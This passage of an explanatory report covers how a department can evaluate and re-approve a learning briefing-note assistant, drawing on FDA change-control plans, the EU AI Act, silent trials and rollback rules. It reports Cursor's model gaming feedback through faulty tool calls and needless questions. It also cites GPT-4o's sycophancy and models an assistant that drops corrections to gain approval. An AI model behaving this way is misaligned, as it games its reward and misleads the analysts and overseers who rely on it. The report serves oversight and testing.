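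With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 10.3% when it learned from verdicts and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. On the first attempt, when there was little to remember, the three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 requests, a difference small enough to be chance. By the fourth attempt, the version with corrections solved 23. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent's success rate rose from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections.

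This comparison separates learning from ability well, because the versions began about level and only those with memory improved. The lessons they stored apparently helped when the same request came back but did little for different ones. Every agent attempted all 97 requests once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round, those with memory had lessons from dozens of other requests to draw on. Yet they did about as well in that round as the agents without memory. For the department, the benefit would depend on how often similar questions recur.

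The version that learned from verdicts produced fewer solutions than the version that learned from corrections, but its solutions were more reliable. After solving a request, it solved the same request again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the version that learned from corrections. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, ran each version only once.

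### Learning from real users

A supplier could let its assistant practise on simulated users before release, which would raise its starting level. If that practice improved the assistant as much as 20 real notes would, the learning assistant in the earlier example would break even at about note 31 instead of note 80. But agents in *Learning on the Job* received accurate feedback after every conversation, and real users give much less.

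An analyst might comment on one note in ten. If the assistant learns nothing from the other nine, its break-even point moves from 80 notes to about 800. At four notes a week, reaching that point would take almost four years, and the department will probably have replaced the assistant by then.

The comments will also be a biased sample. People may reward agreement, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so the assistant could store a lesson not to question analysts' figures. The department should therefore plot the learning curve using graders whose verdicts the assistant never receives.

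Some feedback will be wrong, which lowers the share of good lessons. A company with many users can average out some of these mistakes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained its programming model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. It needed large batches of data because the signal was noisy. In an A/B test of one version, the agent's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An office of twenty analysts produces far too little feedback to detect changes of that size.

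Even with so much data, the model learned some unwanted habits. According to a summary of Cursor's account by the developer news site daily.dev, the model made faulty requests to its software tools to avoid negative scores, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor relies on real users because the computer is easier to simulate than the person supervising the agent, according to the data science site Daily Dose of DS. The simulated users in earlier tests were also more cooperative than real people, so an agent that practised on them might learn little about handling vague requests.

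The agent's simulated past can also be misleading, because researchers often write the record of earlier work themselves. Xu and colleagues found that adding one checking step to such a record removed most of the harm from outdated experience, because agents copied the check. But when the agents built up their own experience, they rarely looked anything up before acting. A test should therefore use memories that the agent built itself.

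None of the three tests of learning used real users, so they cannot show whether a learning curve measured in simulation predicts the one after release. The department can make the simulation harsher by removing nine-tenths of the feedback, delaying the rest and making some of it wrong. If the assistant stops improving under those conditions, it will probably improve little in the office.

The department can measure the real curve by saving a copy of the memory every few weeks during a pilot and testing each copy on the same locked-away questions, with the memory on and off. The assistant must not be able to store anything from the test. If the example's curve is right, the memory should raise the share of sound drafts from 55% to 79% after 80 notes, a rise the department could detect with about 57 drafts in each condition. If a later copy scores worse, the department can look for the lessons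 that changed and restore an earlier copy.

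## How can an approval stay valid while the system keeps changing?

Suppose the department tests the assistant in January and approves it for all twenty analysts. By December the supplier has replaced the model twice, the assistant has stored several hundred lessons, and the analysts have changed how they work. The January test was evidence about a combination of model, stored lessons and working habits that is no longer in use.

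An approval can stop being valid even as the software improves, because analysts may check drafts less carefully once they trust the assistant. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts were faulty in January and analysts caught half of them, so 5 misleading notes reached the minister. An update then cuts the faulty drafts to 6 per 100, but the analysts now trust the assistant and catch only a tenth of them. The minister receives 5.4 misleading notes per 100, although every offline test would show an improvement.

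The alternative to the assistant can change too. In the earlier invented example, the assistant's benefit of 15 points per note becomes a loss of 3 if new analysts get a general chatbot after the approval, even though the assistant has not changed.

The department therefore has to approve a process for changing the system as well as a particular version of it. It needs to decide in advance which changes it will allow, what test each must pass, and when it will go back to an earlier version. Medical device regulators have already worked out much of this.

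### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that developers expect to retrain often. A law enacted in December 2022 lets a manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

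The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance explains these three parts in detail. The description should list a small number of specific changes. A company might plan to retrain its model on more images of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients on whom it had little data. The description should also specify whether software or a person makes each change, how often, and whether every hospital gets the same change. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

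The second part, the modification protocol, covers four matters:

- how the company will collect data and keep the test data away from the developers;
- how it will retrain the model, and what will trigger retraining;
- which measures, pass marks and statistical tests it will use;
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

If a change fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause lay outside the plan. This limit on retesting matters because a bad change with a 5% chance of passing any one test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

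The protocol should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the one originally approved. Suppose the department compared each update only with the one before and tolerated a drop of up to 2 percentage points in the share of sound notes. Ten updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the assistant would end up 15 points worse than the approved version.

The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the tests address those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another, since changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. For example, if one update shortens the assistant's drafts and another moves the references to a separate file, analysts might keep checking sources after either update alone but stop after both.

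Caption Guidance was an early device with such a plan. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before the law existed. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol with measures and pass marks for future changes. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has since authorized plans through all three of its main review routes.

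An advance plan suits Caption Guidance better than a briefing-note assistant, because heart specialists can judge whether an image is good enough to use. For the assistant, the department would first have to settle its rubric for sound notes and show that graders apply it consistently. Otherwise, the pass mark would mean something different at each update.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, exam marking and decisions on public benefits. These systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and another after any "substantial modification". Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the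 provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation.

In the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this exception covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. But a system counts as new, and needs its own assessment, if its intended purpose changes or if a change to its software architecture may affect compliance.

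Neither text specifies how precisely a provider must describe a change. "The assistant will learn from feedback" would fit almost any outcome, so an assessor could not test it. "The assistant will learn which document formats each office prefers, and nothing it learns will affect which files it can open" leaves open which preferences the assistant will learn, but an assessor could still test it.

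Article 15, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The department's assistant could create such a loop even if nobody rates its drafts, because analysts sign and file its notes, and the assistant later finds them in its searches and cites them as evidence.

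Suppose 4% of notes contain a new mistake, and half of all notes take a key claim from an earlier note without checking it. If *x* is the share of notes with a wrong claim in the long run, then approximately

*x* = 4% + 0.5*x*

which gives *x* = 8%. The loop doubles the error rate, even though the assistant makes no more new mistakes than before. The department could break it by excluding notes that the assistant drafted from its searches, or by making it cite the original documents.

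These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk obligations had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I.

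The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the Act, attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden of compliance partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Providers who write a change plan now therefore have to work from the Act's general requirement, with less technical guidance than its drafters intended. A briefing-note assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the department could still use the same test for its own approvals.

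### Introducing a version in stages

A change that passes its offline tests can still fail in use, so the department should introduce important changes gradually. Hospitals often start with a silent trial, in which the system handles real cases as they arrive but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists this method, under the name shadow deployment, among those the FDA is considering for generative AI.

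In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children described a silent trial of a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In earlier testing, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one. On new patients, its AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

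The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected these problems, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The trial let them discover that the model was useless before it could influence anyone's treatment. But an AUC of 0.91 does not show that doctors treat infants better with the model, because no doctor had used it.

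The department could have the assistant draft a note for every new question for four weeks, while analysts write their own notes as usual. At 80 notes a week, graders would have 320 pairs to compare. Even if none of the drafts revealed confidential material, the true rate of leaks could be almost 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to unchanged rubrics. A silent trial also wouldn't show the effect of details that analysts leave out when they type their own requests.

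The next stage is a closely supervised trial with a small group of users. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022, lists what researchers should report when they first use an AI system to support real clinical decisions. The list includes errors, how far users followed the system's advice, and every change to the system during the study, with its date and reason. DECIDE-AI does not set a pass mark, so the department would need its own. The department might give the assistant to four analysts for a month and have a senior colleague read every note before it leaves the office. The developers could fix problems during the month, as long as they logged each fix.

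The department needs a comparison group for the wider release. After the first release, the most informative comparison for each update is often with the version the department approved. Without that comparison, the department might blame an update for a fall in quality that came from a run of difficult questions. Twenty analysts are too few to divide into several groups, but the department could randomly assign each note to the current or the approved version.

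### Conditions for going back

The department should write down its conditions for reversal before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. Some conditions need no statistics. For example, one confirmed leak of a confidential file should be enough to switch the assistant off.

A fall in quality is harder to recognise. Suppose 80% of notes are normally sound, graders check a random 80 notes each month, and the department investigates if 56 or fewer are sound. If quality hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 2% of months, so roughly one year in four will have at least one false alarm. If quality falls to 70%, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off in any month and about a 90% chance of doing so within three months. The department should therefore respond to an alarm by pausing further changes and grading more notes, and return to the previous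 version if the second sample is also poor.

The department also has to be able to restore the old version. The supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and a copy of the memory from March may contain lessons that work badly with the model from September. If analysts have stopped writing their own first drafts, switching the assistant off will not immediately restore their skill. The department could save each approved combination of model, instructions and memory so that it can go back to one, and have every analyst write an occasional note unaided so that they can still work without the assistant.

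### When approval trains the assistant

An assistant that learns from users' approval can become more popular and less useful at the same time. In the earlier example, where a fifth of questions contained a wrong figure, approval was 84% for an assistant that corrected them all and 90% for one that accepted them all. A single assistant can move from the first kind to the second. If it corrects a share *q* of the wrong figures, its approval rate is

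90% − 6*q* percentage points

Each correction that the assistant abandons raises its approval. An assistant that stores lessons from its most popular replies might change like this:

| Time | Wrong figures corrected | Approval | Notes left with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 95% | 84.3% | 1 in 100 |
| After six months | 60% | 86.4% | 8 in 100 |
| After a year | 20% | 88.8% | 16 in 100 |

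A manager who watched only the approval rate would see steady progress. The analysts couldn't correct that impression, because they don't know which of their figures are wrong.

The department could expose the decline by repeating a fixed test, such as its 40 paired questions with correct and wrong figures. The assistant would correct about 38 of the 40 wrong figures at release and 24 after six months, a fall much too large to be chance. The department could also repeat a test for flattery, and check that the assistant admits when the department's files don't contain the answer to a question.

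These tests work only if the questions and results never enter the assistant's memory or the supplier's training data. They also detect only faults that somebody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. To look for other faults, experienced analysts could compare unlabelled drafts from the current and approved versions every few months and explain their preferences. If the approved version is no longer available, they can use drafts saved from it, as long as the current version gets the same questions and files.

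### How much change should a plan allow?

An advance plan can include only changes that somebody can describe and test, which may exclude the most valuable ones. In January, for example, nobody could have listed what the assistant later learned, that questions about rent subsidies often turn out to be about building land. But if the assistant is allowed to learn anything, the January evaluation is weak evidence of how it behaves in December. The department would then depend on monitoring, which finds a problem only after some notes have gone wrong, and only if the problem affects something the department measures.

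The FDA faces the same choice. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorization in return for strong monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes afterwards.

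Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) favours this exchange. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics helps companies bring such devices to market, so it would benefit from lighter requirements, but a single study is still weak evidence about a system that changes every week. Lenz adds that generative AI may drift without any distinct change. A rule that requires new tests only after design changes would miss this drift.

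Lenz also doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction, because the agency has suggested similar exchanges before but been reluctant to make them. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

How far monitoring can replace earlier tests depends on how much harm occurs before it works. The twenty analysts write about 350 notes a month. If the share of sound notes falls by 10 points and the monthly alarm has a 54% chance of noticing, the expected number of extra unsound notes before an alarm is about

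350 × 0.10 / 0.54 = 65

The department might accept that for routine notes, which officials can correct. A hospital could not accept 65 wrong doses.

Tests before each change have a cost too, because they will reject some good versions. Suppose the current and approved versions each write notes on the same 100 locked-away questions, and about 80% of the notes are sound. A new version passes if it produces at most three fewer sound notes than the approved one. If the verdicts on the two notes for each question have a correlation of 0.5, the chances of passing are roughly as follows:

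| True quality compared with the approved version | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5 points better | 98% |
| Equal | 81% |
| 5 points worse | 35% |
| 10 points worse | 5% |

The test blocks most serious declines, but it also rejects about one in five versions that are just as good as the approved one. It always compares new versions with the approved one, so small losses that pass one by one cannot build up unnoticed.

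The department can combine the two approaches by leaving the content of lessons open and limiting what they may affect. The assistant could learn that rent questions often concern land, since an analyst can check that in the draft. It could not learn to search restricted files or to stop questioning figures, because the tests would block any copy of the memory that led it to do either. The first evaluation would then still apply, but only to the qualities that the department keeps testing.

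### A change plan for the assistant

A first plan might fit on a page. It would begin with the assistant's intended use, which is to draft two-page notes for policy analysts, who check and sign every one. It would then list the changes that need no new approval.

| Planned change | How it takes effect | What it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about sources, layout and each office's preferences | The assistant collects them, and the department releases them weekly | No leak in the confidentiality tests, and at least 36 of 40 wrong figures corrected with no more than 2 correct ones disputed |
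| Reworded drafting instructions | Staff make the change, at most once a month | The same tests, plus the 100-question comparison with the approved version |
| A new model from the supplier | Staff install it after notice from the supplier | All of these, then two weeks of silent running and a month with four supervised analysts |

The rest of the plan would set these rules:

1. Anything else needs a new approval. This includes giving the assistant to another department, sending notes without an analyst's signature, and learning from thumbs-up ratings.
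2. Staff record every failed test and do not install the change. They may repeat a test only after finding a cause unrelated to the change, such as a corrupted file.
3. Each quarter, analysts review 40 drafts, 20 of which contain a planted error. If they catch fewer than 7, the department pauses all changes and reviews how they check drafts. They know that such exercises take place, and none of these drafts leaves the office.
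4. The department conducts randomized audits of the weekly lessons, since it otherwise releases them on test scores alone.
5. A confirmed leak switches the assistant off. Two poor monthly samples in a row restore the last approved version, including its memory.
6. An official who is not responsible for the assistant's success decides whether these conditions have been met, and tells analysts what has changed.
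7. The approval expires after a year, or sooner if analysts get another tool that could do the same job. To renew it, the department repeats the comparison with the best alternative.

The pass marks are starting points. For example, if analysts caught half of the planted errors in January, they would catch fewer than 7 of 20 about 6% of the time by chance alone, so one poor result is a reason to review the approval rather than reverse it.

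The plan works only if the supplier cooperates. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes with their model suppliers. The department needs the same terms, plus access to the old model while the new one is on trial, and these will be easier to get before it signs the contract.
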